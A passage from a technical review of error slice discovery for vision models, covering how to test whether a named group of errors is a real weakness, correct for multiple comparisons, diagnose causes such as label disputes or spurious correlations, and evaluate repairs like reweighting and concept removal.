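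Sending captions also limits what the language model can suggest. If the captions of a set of chest X-rays don't mention the drains, GPT-4o cannot propose "no chest drain" as the reason for the missed cases, even if the drains are clearly visible in the images.

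## Testing whether a named group is a real weakness

An analyst who has named a group of errors doesn't yet know whether the model does worse on that group. Slice discovery methods look for errors, so they mostly show the members of a group on which the model failed. Suppose a detector misses broccoli in 30% of all the photographs that contain it, and also in 30% of the 500 photographs that show it in a bowl. A method could easily show the analyst 20 of the 150 misses with bowls. "Broccoli in a bowl" would describe all 20, even though the detector misses broccoli no more often in bowls than it does overall.

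Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, looked for this selection effect in the captions from Domino, which clusters images by their CLIP embeddings and errors. They ran Domino on ImageNet classifiers for six classes, such as "banana" and "broom", and collected 50 new web images for each caption that made sense. A large vision transformer failed on only 10% of the new images that fit the caption "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom".

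The transformer's failure rate across all captions averaged 8.6% for one version of Domino and 7.3% for another, compared with 11.5% on ImageNet's validation images. Gao and colleagues conclude that the captions describe groups with failure rates close to the baseline. That is somewhat harsh, because ImageNet can count a correct answer as an error when a photograph shows several objects, and the new test didn't. New images found with just the class name, as in "a photo of a broom", had a failure rate of 1.3%, so the captions do describe harder images than usual, but the transformer still classifies more than 90% of them correctly.

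Descriptions that people refined through testing were better at predicting failures on new images. In AdaVision, the tool from the same paper, a person types a description, marks which of the retrieved images the model gets wrong, and receives more images like the failures. They can then revise the description and repeat the process. On new images matching the final descriptions, the average failure rate was 28.5%. The comparison isn't quite even, because AdaVision could search five billion web images while Domino had only the validation set.

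### How often people's hypotheses are correct

Johnson and colleagues measured how often people form correct hypotheses from slices. They trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, to recognise objects in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, without planting any faults. For each of five classes (airplane, train, giraffe, skis and broccoli), they then computed four slices with each of three methods.

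Besides Domino, the researchers used PlaneSpot, which reduces the network's last-layer activations to two dimensions, adds the network's confidence as a third and fits a mixture model. PlaneSpot ranks groups by their error rate times their number of errors, which favours large groups. For comparison, they also made groups by drawing errors at random.

Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 slices. For each slice, they saw 20 images with the errors outlined in red, wrote one description of a group on which the network does badly, and marked the images that fit it. This produced 180 hypotheses, three for each of the 60 slices.

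To check a hypothesis, the researchers ranked photographs of the class by their CLIP similarity to the description, went through the top 80 and kept up to 40 that fit. They did this without knowing which method had produced the slice or how often the network was wrong on the images they chose. They found at least 15 fitting photographs for 136 of the hypotheses. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy on the 100 photographs that CLIP ranked closest to "a photo of [class]".

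By this standard, 51% of the hypotheses were correct. The share was 35% for random errors, 49% for PlaneSpot and 73% for Domino. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Someone who acted on a PlaneSpot slice without testing it would therefore be wrong about half the time.

How well a description fit the images did not predict whether it was correct. With Domino and PlaneSpot, people marked about 13 of the 20 images as fitting their description, compared with 9 for random errors. But the number of fitting images had a rank correlation of only 0.08 with the performance gap, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When a description fit at least 15 of the 20 images, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions from the two methods. This undermines the common practice of judging slice discovery methods by whether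 a person can see what the images in a slice have in common.

People also described the same slice differently. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices, and all three descriptions differed for 30%. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could use these differences by discussing several candidate hypotheses for each slice.

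### How the test images affect the result

These percentages depend heavily on how the researchers selected their test images. CLIP tends to rank clear, unobstructed views of an object first. The network found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli photographs. Comparing a CLIP-selected group with the whole class could therefore hide a real weakness, so the researchers compared two CLIP-selected groups instead.

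They also tried two alternatives. In the first, they compared the same test images with the whole class. In the second, they compared images that matched the hypothesis better than the class name with the whole class.

| Slices from | Correct, main method | Correct, compared with whole class | Correct, contrastive search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random errors | 35% | 20% | 48% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 41% | 67% |
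| Domino | 73% | 53% | 89% |

The order of the methods is the same in every column, but the shares vary by up to 36 points. In a small trial with five hypotheses, the network's accuracy on images that fit the hypotheses was 47% with the ordinary search and 30% with the contrastive one. That 17-point difference comes entirely from the search and is nearly as large as the gap required to count a hypothesis as "correct".

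The test images also came from the same collection that the slice discovery methods searched, so some may have been in the original slices. Any overlap would make the hypotheses look more accurate than they are. With only 15 test images and an accuracy of around 80%, the measured gap has a standard error of about 11 points, so some of the verdicts are probably wrong.

The results may not carry over to other settings, since the participants were students, the network was small and there were few classes. Radiologists might describe X-ray slices better than students describe photographs of skis. The participants saw a fixed grid of 20 images, and several wanted to look up other images to check their ideas.

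Later user studies don't establish whether a named group is a real weakness because they mostly measured opinions. Chen and colleagues had four practitioners compare HiBug2 with the original HiBug on a bear classifier and say which they preferred for coherence, coverage, insight and ease of use. "Insight" included whether a slice matched the failures the participants expected, which rewards plausible hypotheses whether or not they are true. The experts who tried VISLIX rated its explanations, but that study didn't test the explanations on new images either.

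### Running the test

A fair test settles as much as possible before anyone sees how the model does on the new images:

1. Write the hypothesis so that someone else could sort images by it. For "people feeding a giraffe", Johnson and colleagues required at least one person in the picture, and food in either the person's hand or the giraffe's mouth. "Stop signs far away from the camera" needs a distance or a size in pixels.
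2. Choose the smallest gap that would matter and the number of images to collect.
3. Collect images that the discovery method has not searched, and decide which ones fit the description without looking at the model's output.
4. Run the model and compute the gap, with a confidence interval. The comparison images should come from the same source and the same kind of search.
5. Look for counterexamples.

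Testing a group on new images isn't enough if the model's predictions help decide which images belong to it. Domino uses predictions to form its slices. If an analyst sorts new images with Domino's fitted slices, the errors will tend to fall into the same slices as before, and those slices will again show high error rates.

Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, describe a similar problem in ordinary clustering. Standard tests for a difference between two clusters' averages give far too many false positives, even when one dataset is used to define the clusters and another to test them. For example, if someone splits numbers from a single bell curve at the middle and sorts new numbers by the same cut, the "high" group will always have a higher average. A description in words avoids this problem if the person applying it can't see the predictions.

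Suppose a detector misses 30% of all bicycles. One slice has 40 images with 24 errors, and most of them seem to show bicycles leaning against walls. The analyst collects 40 new photographs of leaning bicycles, and the detector misses 14 of them, or 35%. A common formula for a 95% confidence interval, the Wilson interval, is

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where p̂ is the observed error rate, n is the number of images and z = 1.96. With p̂ = 0.35 and n = 40, the interval runs from about 22% to 50%.

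The gap has shrunk from 30 points to 5, and the interval easily includes the average of 30%. The same formula gives 45% to 74% for the original slice, but that interval overstates the evidence of a weakness because the formula assumes that nobody selected the images for their errors. Greenland and colleagues explain in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (2016) that the 95% describes how often such intervals would contain the true value over many studies if all the assumptions held.

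The new result doesn't prove that leaning bicycles are easy to detect. A test with 40 images would put the whole interval above 30% about four times in five if the true gap were 20 points, but less than one time in three if it were 10 points. The analyst would need about 350 images to narrow the interval to roughly 5 points on either side.

Counterexamples help correct a description that is close but wrong. In the study by Yan and colleagues, the expert who searched for cars in snow concluded from the examples that detection could suffer when snow or branches cover a car, or when visibility is poor. To separate these explanations, an analyst could look for uncovered cars on snowy roads and for cars under branches in summer. If the detector finds the uncovered cars but misses those under branches, the problem is the covering, and collecting more pictures of snowy roads may not help much.

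Johnson and colleagues point out that most tools retrieve the images most similar to those that already support a hypothesis, which can reinforce an analyst's first impression. They propose tools that retrieve examples that contradict the hypothesis instead.

### Comparing two groups

Two groups can really differ even if their intervals overlap, though analysts often take overlap to mean that there is no real difference. Suppose a detector misses 60 of 200 bicycles by day and 80 of 200 by night. The intervals overlap, at about 24% to 37% and 33% to 47%, but a test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.04. If the true rates were equal, a difference at least this large would occur about 4% of the time.

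The intervals extend about 6.4 and 6.8 points on either side of the estimates, so they overlap unless the estimates are more than about 13 points apart. But errors in two independent estimates partly cancel out, so the margin for the difference is only √(6.4² + 6.8²), or about 9.3 points. The observed difference of 10 points exceeds this margin even though the intervals overlap. An analyst should therefore compute an interval for the difference itself.

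Two intervals that don't overlap indicate a significant difference, under the same assumptions. If one interval contains the other group's estimate, the p-value for the difference is above 0.05. Neither rule corrects for having searched through many groups first.

### Testing many groups

Nine yes-or-no concepts define 162 groups with one or two conditions. If none of the groups is a real weakness and an analyst tests each at the 5% level, about eight will pass by chance (0.05 × 162 = 8.1). This average holds even though the groups overlap. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding would be

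1 − (1 − α)^m,

a formula that *Context-Aware Testing* (2024) applies to slices, with α as the significance level and m as the number of tests. For 162 tests it comes to 99.98%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 162 tests, each group needs a p-value below 0.05/162, or about 0.0003. This keeps the chance of any false finding below 5%, but it misses many real weaknesses.

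The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the average share of false findings among the reported groups. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank r for which

p₍ᵣ₎ ≤ q × r/m,

and reports the first r groups. With q = 0.10 and 162 groups, a single finding needs a p-value of at most 0.0006. If there are 30 findings, the last needs only 0.0185. Chung and colleagues prefer a third method for SliceFinder, alpha-investing, which tests groups in sequence, spends part of an error budget on each test and earns some back with each finding. It works best when the likeliest weaknesses come first, as they tend to in SliceFinder's search.

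An analyst can also search one part of the data and test the best candidates on another. If the search reduces 162 groups to ten, the second test needs to correct for only ten comparisons. Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, show how much a held-out test can change a result. They studied error patterns in a language model, but the same statistics apply to images. In one analysis, 20 of 34 candidate properties were associated with a difference in error rates of at least 10 points. One difference was 36 points, with a p-value of 0.008 that rose to 0.28 after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. On held-out questions, that difference was 5 points.

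In simulations with samples of 115 to 160 questions, their cautious procedure confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10% of the time. It confirmed a true difference 80% of the time only when the difference was about 36 points or more. A group that fails the test on a small sample may therefore still be a real weakness.

Safety cases need the opposite evidence, that no group is unacceptably bad. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (Cherian and Candès, 2023) provides methods for both tasks. To certify that a model performs adequately, Cherian and Candès repeatedly resample the test data with replacement and record the largest deviation over all the groups each time, after adjusting for group size. The 95th percentile of these deviations sets margins that hold for every group at once.

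To flag bad groups, they instead limit the share of flags that are false, because wrongly certifying a group is worse than wrongly flagging one. They tested this on 58 groups of defendants rated by COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts reoffending, and flagged a group only if the evidence indicated that its false positive rate was more than 5 points above average. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also recommends setting the allowed gap in advance. With 10,000 images in a group, an error rate of 6% differs significantly from an average of 5%, but few engineers would retrain a network to fix a one-point gap.

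Interactive tools make it easy to run many comparisons without counting them, since every brushed region and typed query is an informal test. In *Investigating the Effect of the Multiple Comparisons Problem in Visual Analysis*, Zgraggen, Zhao and colleagues (2018) let people explore artificial datasets with known answers and found that over 60% of the insights these people reported were false.

People may be more careful when mistakes cost them money and the display shows uncertainty. In *Odds and Insights*, Sarma, Pu and colleagues (2024) paid participants according to the quality of their decisions about 12 to 20 graphs at a time. Those who saw confidence intervals or probability curves did better on average than a rule that tests every graph without correcting for multiple comparisons, but worse than the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Those who saw only the data points did worse than the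 uncorrected rule. Tools for error analysis should therefore show an interval next to each slice's error rate and apply the correction automatically.

### Hypotheses about relations between objects

*GH-ESD* avoids much of the selection effect by writing hypotheses first and then scoring both errors and correct detections against them. Some hypotheses come from a language model given only a description of the task, and others come from captions of regions in a sample of the images. The hypotheses can describe relations between objects as well as resemblances, such as a dumpster that looks like a truck, so they can cover false alarms too.

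A vision-language model then answers whether each object or region fits the hypothesis. Before choosing a word, it gives "yes" and "no" numerical scores, z(yes) and z(no), which GH-ESD turns into a matching score:

c = e^z(yes) / (e^z(yes) + e^z(no)).

If "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 0, c is about 0.88. GH-ESD keeps the objects with c above 0.5, sorts them by score and slides a window along the list. It fits a line to the errors in each window and accepts the hypothesis if the steepest upward slope exceeds 0.2.

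This test is weak because taking the steepest of many slopes is another way to select a chance result. The rule allows windows with as few as five objects. If their scores are 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.96 and 0.98, and the model gets only the last one wrong, the slope is 10, fifty times the threshold. An alternative version seems easier to defend. It requires a rank correlation of at least 0.5 and a p-value below 0.05. It separated real from false hypotheses about as well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.78 against 0.77, and its results remained stable under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

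Both versions can also overlook a real weakness. If a detector misses 60% of partly hidden bicycles regardless of how clearly they fit the description, the error rate doesn't rise with the score. GH-ESD rejected "very distant cars" because the trend was inconsistent, but distant cars may still be harder to detect than near ones. An analyst should also compute the ordinary performance gap.

To test the method, its developers built a dataset called GESD from about 12,000 street scenes, everyday photographs and pictures of faces. They pooled the errors of four object detectors and a segmentation network. Three computer vision researchers then defined 21 error slices for detection and 21 for segmentation, and annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these slices.

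On the detection slices, GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2 and 0.31 for HiBug. Its lead over HiBug2 was larger for false alarms (0.64 vs. 0.51) than for missed objects (0.79 vs. 0.72), as one would expect if descriptions of resemblance help. It scored 1.0 for dumpsters mistaken for trucks, but only 0.2 for strollers mistaken for bicycles, where its closest hypothesis was "folding bicycle". On the segmentation slices it averaged 0.81, with no other method for comparison, and it found no match for the slice of surfboards missed on land.

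For every object outside the defined slices, the benchmark's developers replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers. This makes the benchmark easier than real use, because it removes all the scattered errors that could make a false hypothesis look true. It also means a hypothesis about a real weakness that the three researchers overlooked would count as false.

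## Finding the cause of a group of errors and repairing the model

A confirmed weakness can have several causes, and they need different repairs. If a detector misses cyclists at dusk, the annotators may have drawn the boxes badly, the training data may contain few such cyclists, the network may rely on a daylight background, or the pictures may be too dark for anyone to see the cyclist. More photographs of cyclists at dusk could help if the training data has too few or the network relies on the background, but not if the boxes are badly drawn or the pictures are too dark.

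### Telling four causes apart

| Cause | Evidence for it | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong or disputed labels | People who relabel the images, without seeing the old labels or the predictions, disagree with the old labels or with each other | Correct the labels, or record the disagreement |
| Missing information | People who see only what the network sees can't answer either | Use a better camera or a second input, let the model decline to answer, or change the requirement |
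| Too few examples | The concept is rare in the training images of every class | Collect or generate images of all the classes with that concept |
| Spurious correlation | The concept is common in one class and rare in another, and pushes predictions towards the first | Add counterexamples, change the training weights, or remove the concept |

Checking the labels first makes sense because the other tests use error rates, which depend on the labels. Xuan and colleagues suggest a rule of thumb that the labels may be wrong if accuracy is low but the heatmaps highlight the right part of the image.

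The check should include images that the model supposedly got right, because rechecking only the errors can lower the measured error rate but can't raise it. For example, if a slice has 100 images and 20 errors, and relabelling shows that the model was right on 8 of the 20, the error rate seems to fall to 12%. But if the model and the label were both wrong on 4 of the other 80 images, the true rate is 16%.

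To test whether an image lacks the information a network needs, people should be shown the same crop at the same resolution as the network. They may be unable to judge a distant pedestrian's age even though the label is correct, for instance because a simulator supplied it. Comparing several models gives weaker evidence that information is missing. Chen and colleagues found that the worst tenth of each model's slices overlapped by 86% on average among four detectors, but only by 31% among three classifiers. They attribute the detectors' shared failures to the difficulty of the task and the classifiers' failures more to their data. But models can also fail alike because they learned from similar data or because the test labels are wrong.

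Counting training images by class helps to separate the last two causes. Suppose a network was trained on 1,000 images of cats and 1,000 of dogs, and now fails on cats in snow and cats on grass. If the training data has 12 cats and 15 dogs in snow, the network had too few training images with snow. If it has 20 cats and 600 dogs on grass, the network has probably learned to associate grass with "dog". An analyst can test this by running the network on images of empty lawns and empty rooms. If it predicts "dog" much more often for the lawns, grass alone is influencing the prediction.

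The repair depends on this difference. For the errors on grass, the engineer needs more images of cats on grass or of dogs elsewhere. For the errors in snow, adding 200 images of cats and none of dogs would create a new correlation between snow and cats, and the network might start to mistake dogs in snow for cats. If the model is a concept bottleneck, the engineer can also check its predicted concepts to see whether a concept was predicted wrongly or the image had a rare combination of concepts.

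### Brain scans on which the experts disagree

Görge and colleagues used ScrutinAI to study their brain-bleed network, whose errors may have several of these causes at once. They tested it on 490 CT scans that three senior radiologists had labelled independently. A fourth set of labels combined the judgements of three other neuroradiologists.

The network's accuracy depended on which labels it was measured against. It was 88.0% against the third radiologist's labels, with a bleed marked in 193 scans, and 92.4% against the fourth set of labels, with a bleed marked in 217 scans.

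| Label sets that mark a bleed | Scans | Network finds a bleed | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All four | 161 | 155 | 96% |
| Three | 37 | 25 | 68% |
| Two | 28 | 11 | 39% |
| One | 25 | 3 | 12% |

These shares are calculated from the counts. The paper gives 61% and 44% for the last two rows, which don't match the counts. 61% is the share that the network missed when two label sets marked a bleed.

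The network's results match the experts' most closely when the experts agree with each other. This may be because the disputed scans show real bleeds so faint that only some experts noticed them, or because some experts mistook harmless artefacts for bleeds. If all 251 scans in the table show a bleed, the network found 194 of them, or 77%. If only the scans with at least three marks show one, it found 180 of 198, or 91%, and raised 14 false alarms on the other 53.

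In the first case the network needs more training on faint bleeds, and in the second the labels need correcting. Counting the experts' votes can't show which case applies, because a faint bleed and a convincing artefact would both divide the experts. Telling them apart would take evidence from outside the original scan, such as a later scan or surgical findings.

Disagreement may also have affected the training. Görge and colleagues assume that the training labels, which came from 60 radiologists, contain similar noise. They suggest comparing the network with one trained on a single expert's labels, but have not done so.

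The epidural bleeds are even harder to explain. An epidural bleed lies just outside the brain's tough outer membrane, while a subdural bleed lies just inside it. A majority vote of the three senior radiologists identified the 13 epidural cases mentioned earlier, of which the network flagged 11 as subdural and one as epidural. Six of the 13 also had a subdural bleed, so up to six of the subdural flags may have been correct. The network therefore wrongly flagged at least five of the other seven scans as subdural.

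Görge and colleagues point out that epidural bleeds were rare in the training data, which suggests that too few examples caused the errors. But in four of the seven scans, at least one expert had also marked a subdural bleed, so the labels are in dispute too. The published counts are also inconsistent. In 19 scans, at least three of the four label sets mark an epidural bleed. At least two of the three senior radiologists must therefore have marked one in each of these scans, yet the majority vote gives only 13.

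An analyst could start with the scans that all the experts label epidural and not subdural. If the network labels even these scans subdural, disputed test labels can't be the cause of those errors, and adding epidural scans to the training data would be a sensible first repair.

### Collecting and generating images

Adding training images for a weak slice often improves it, but few studies report enough to show whether other slices got worse. *SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed existing training photographs. It selected properties that appeared in less than 5% of the images and on which accuracy was at least one percentage point below average. An image generator then gave other photographs the same property, for example by turning a bag pink, while keeping their outlines. A vision-language model discarded the failed edits before the network was retrained on the rest.

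*Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) describes a simpler repair, moving images that match a slice's description from the validation set to the training set. Yan and colleagues searched the training data for images that matched eight slices where their person detector was weak, then trained the detector on those images for one more pass.

| Repair | Weak slices | Other slices | Overall |
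| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xu and colleagues, ten types of object | Pink objects 69.9% → 74.8%, fabric textures 65.9% → 75.6% | Rocky backgrounds unchanged | 71.8% → 74.1% |
| *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, hair colour | Worst group 37.8% → 59.8% | Not reported separately | 95.3% → 95.4% |
| The same method, chest X-rays | Worst group 40.3% → 70.1% | Not reported separately | 86.7% → 88.7% |
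| Yan and colleagues, people | Mean precision 0.48 → 0.57, mean recall 0.72 → 0.78 | Not reported separately | Precision 0.61 → 0.66, recall 0.80 → 0.83 |

Some of the improvement comes from having more data of any kind. Adding the same number of random images to the training set raised accuracy in the worst group to 42.4% for hair colour and 50.0% for X-rays. These increases were about a fifth and a third, respectively, of the gains from chosen images. As a control, Yan and colleagues trained the detector for another pass over the original data, which lowered its mean average precision, a combined score for finding and locating objects, from 75.4% to 72.7%. Training on the matching images raised it to 78.5%.

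Chen and colleagues report a similar advantage for images chosen by slice. Their bear classifier's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9% with these images and to 81.7% with random ones. A detector's score rose from 65.1% to 68.3% with images chosen by slice and to 65.5% with random ones. These are overall scores, so they don't show which slices improved.

Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a repair because the weak groups are often small. In the hair-colour test, it rose by only 0.1 points while accuracy in the worst group rose by 22. An equally large loss in another small group could likewise have little effect on overall accuracy. Worst-group accuracy was 59.8% after the repair, so every group was at least that accurate, but another group could have fallen from 90% to 60% without affecting this figure.

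Small slices also make the gains uncertain. The percentages for pink objects fit 72 correct answers out of 103 before the repair and 77 afterwards, a difference of five photographs. Yan and colleagues measured their gains on the same images they had used to choose the extra training data, so the gains might be smaller on new images.

Studies that do report results on other slices show that some of these slices got worse. The retraining on white, sitting teddy bears described earlier lowered accuracy on slices that shared neither property. In Yan and colleagues' test, recall on one of the eight slices fell from 0.776 to 0.763.

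A repair can harm the group it is meant to help. Xu and colleagues tested this with a CLIP network trained to detect lipstick. Yellow and red hair were both rare, but only people with yellow hair had unusually low accuracy. Adding images with yellow hair raised accuracy for that group by 5.14 points, but adding images with red hair lowered accuracy for people with red hair by 0.81 points. Rarity alone therefore does not justify generating images.

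Repairing one property can also leave related failures in place. Xu and colleagues' first lipstick network had ten weak groups. Adding images of sad faces reduced this to seven, and combining sad faces with red hair and brown skin reduced it to four. With 10,000 added images, sad faces alone gave slightly better overall accuracy, 91.76% against 91.71%, but accuracy on sad faces was still only 90.66%. After a repair, an engineer should therefore rerun the tests for all known slices, preferably on new images.

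### Reweighting the training data

If an engineer can't get more images, the existing ones can count for more. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. *Group DRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over groups g of L_g(θ),

where θ stands for the network's weights and L_g is the average loss in group g.

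Suppose the large group, with 95% of the images, has a loss of 0.1 and the small group has a loss of 1.5. A change to the network would raise the large group's loss to 0.2 and lower the small group's to 0.8. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, which would rise from 0.17 to 0.23, so it would not make this change. Group DRO would make it, because it minimizes the highest group loss, which would fall from 1.5 to 0.8.

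Delzer and Bender observed this trade-off on a dataset of artificial squares. Before the repair, the network misclassified nearly all the images in the minority groups. Group DRO corrected about half of these errors but reduced accuracy in the majority groups. On another version of the dataset, Group DRO helped the minority groups and majority accuracy stayed high, but the network became less confident.

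*Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) uses simulations to examine a different method, which weights the data before training. It finds that the weights implicitly push the model towards *demographic parity*, where every group receives positive predictions at the same rate. This causes errors if the groups really differ. For example, if a disease is more common in a small group of patients, equal rates would mean missing more of that group's cases. In the simulations, small groups with a higher rate of positives were harmed most, and overall accuracy didn't reveal this. The simulated data don't show how large the effect is on images.

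Reweighting can improve an object detector, at least for the class it targets. *GH-ESD*, the method that tests written hypotheses, identified bicycles partly hidden by a person as a weakness, then gave images matching this description more weight while fine-tuning a detector. It reports that mean average precision for bicycles rose from 27.2 to 33.6, while fine-tuning on all bicycle images without extra weights reached only 28.6. The published results don't include separate figures for the partly hidden bicycles or any figures for other classes. Pedestrians would be worth checking, since the reweighted detector might falsely detect bicycles behind them.

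Groups found automatically can work about as well for reweighting as groups labelled by people. *DEXTER* (2025) reports that on CelebA, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 90.0% and an average accuracy of 93.3% with human group labels, compared with 90.4% and 93.2% with groups based on automatically found keywords.

### Removing the concept

When a network relies on a background or another irrelevant feature, engineers can also try to make that feature useless. AttributionScanner, which clusters images by what the network relied on, does this with noise. After experts mark slices as spurious, it alters the images in those slices by

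x′ = x + m ⊙ z,

where x is the image, m is the heatmap, z is random noise, and ⊙ multiplies them pixel by pixel. The noise is strongest where the network was looking, so retraining on the altered images should teach it to look elsewhere.

Xuan and colleagues tried this on the gray-hair network and the network for waterbirds and landbirds. Experts marked five slices for the gray-hair network and six for the bird network, and the system spread these marks to similar images. The table gives accuracy on unaltered images and on images with noise added to irrelevant or relevant regions.

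| Test images | Hair, before → after | Birds, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaltered | 98.03% → 98.08% | 85.74% → 90.41% |
| Noise on irrelevant regions | 97.21% → 98.16% | 82.99% → 87.41% |
| Noise on relevant regions | 97.62% → 96.02% | 82.83% → 77.90% |

A network that relies on hair should do worse when noise covers the hair than when it covers the background. The original network instead did slightly better with noise on the hair. After retraining, it did worse with noise on the hair than on the background.

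The second row is weak evidence because retraining used the same kind of noise, so the networks may have learned to tolerate it. Noise tolerance can't explain the lower accuracy in the third row, which suggests that both networks now rely more on the relevant regions. The bird network's higher accuracy on unaltered images, 56 more correct answers out of 1,199, is also good evidence. The hair network's overall accuracy barely improved. Xuan and colleagues don't report accuracy by slice after the repair, so it is unclear whether the slice with 72% accuracy improved or others got worse.

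*ESCAPE* (Ahn, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents an interactive tool that removes a concept from the network's activations without changing the images. It distinguishes "missing" associations, such as a lack of black cats in the training data, from "misleading" ones, such as too many dogs on grass. The removal method is for misleading associations, since examples that are missing from the data can't be edited.

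An analyst defines a concept by choosing a few image segments, such as patches of grass. ESCAPE averages the segments' activations to get a concept vector c. It rescales the activations of segments and images so that different concepts are easier to tell apart, then computes the cosine similarity between c and each image's activations.

From this it derives two rankings. The first, A, orders images by their similarity to the concept. The second, E, favours images for which this concept stands out more than the others. With both expressed as values between 0 and 1, the combined score is

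1 / (0.2/E + 0.8/A).

An image with A = 0.9 and E = 0.5 scores about 0.78, while one with the values reversed scores about 0.55, so similarity counts for more. ESCAPE adds up the scores for all the dogs in the training data and subtracts the total for the cats. A positive result means the concept is more strongly associated with dogs than with cats. Because these are totals, not averages, a class with more images can get a higher total even if the concept is equally common in both.

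ESCAPE connects the concept to the errors by applying TCAV to the misclassified images, with c as the concept vector. A plot shows both measures for each concept. Grass is suspicious if it is more associated with dogs than with cats in the training data and also shifts the model's predictions for misclassified cats towards "dog".

The repair subtracts the part of an image's activations v that points along c:

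v′ = v − (v·c / ‖c‖²) c.

If v = (3, 1) and c = (1, 1), the dot product is 4 and ‖c‖² is 2, so the method subtracts (2, 2) and leaves (1, −1), which is at right angles to c. ESCAPE does this for the training images most strongly associated with the concept, and the analyst chooses how many.

This can remove useful information if c mixes several things. One expert found that the images most strongly associated with the concept "person" included white and yellow cats, and suspected that the network confused skin with light fur. If so, removing "person" might also remove some information about fur.

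Ahn and colleagues tested the repair on photographs of cats and dogs in which they had strengthened the link between grass and dogs. Removing grass from 200 training images halved the difference between the classes and raised overall accuracy from 91.8% to 93.2%. Accuracy also rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points in six other tests on these photographs and three other sets of images. Applying the same procedure to randomly chosen images lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

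The gains are small, and the results don't include accuracy for images of cats on grass, which the repair was meant to improve. Dogs on grass may have become harder to recognise, since the network could no longer use the grass as a clue.

The evidence that ESCAPE helps people find such associations is stronger. In one study, the researchers planted five associations by removing training images. Half of the 22 participants used ESCAPE, and the other half used a confusion matrix with a list of images.

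| Planted association | Found with ESCAPE | Found with the simpler tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cages with cats | 8 of 11 | 2 of 11 |
| Grass with dogs | 7 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| People with dogs | 6 of 11 | 4 of 11 |
| Red or pink objects with cats | 1 of 11 | 0 of 11 |
| Jeans or sky blue with dogs | 0 of 11 | 1 of 11 |

ESCAPE users made 22 of the 55 possible discoveries, compared with 8 of 55 for users of the other tool. Almost nobody found the two weakest associations with either tool. Participants also chose a concept to remove and how many images to change, but the study didn't measure whether their choices improved the network. Three participants found the repair display less useful than the rest of the tool or weren't sure that a repair was necessary.
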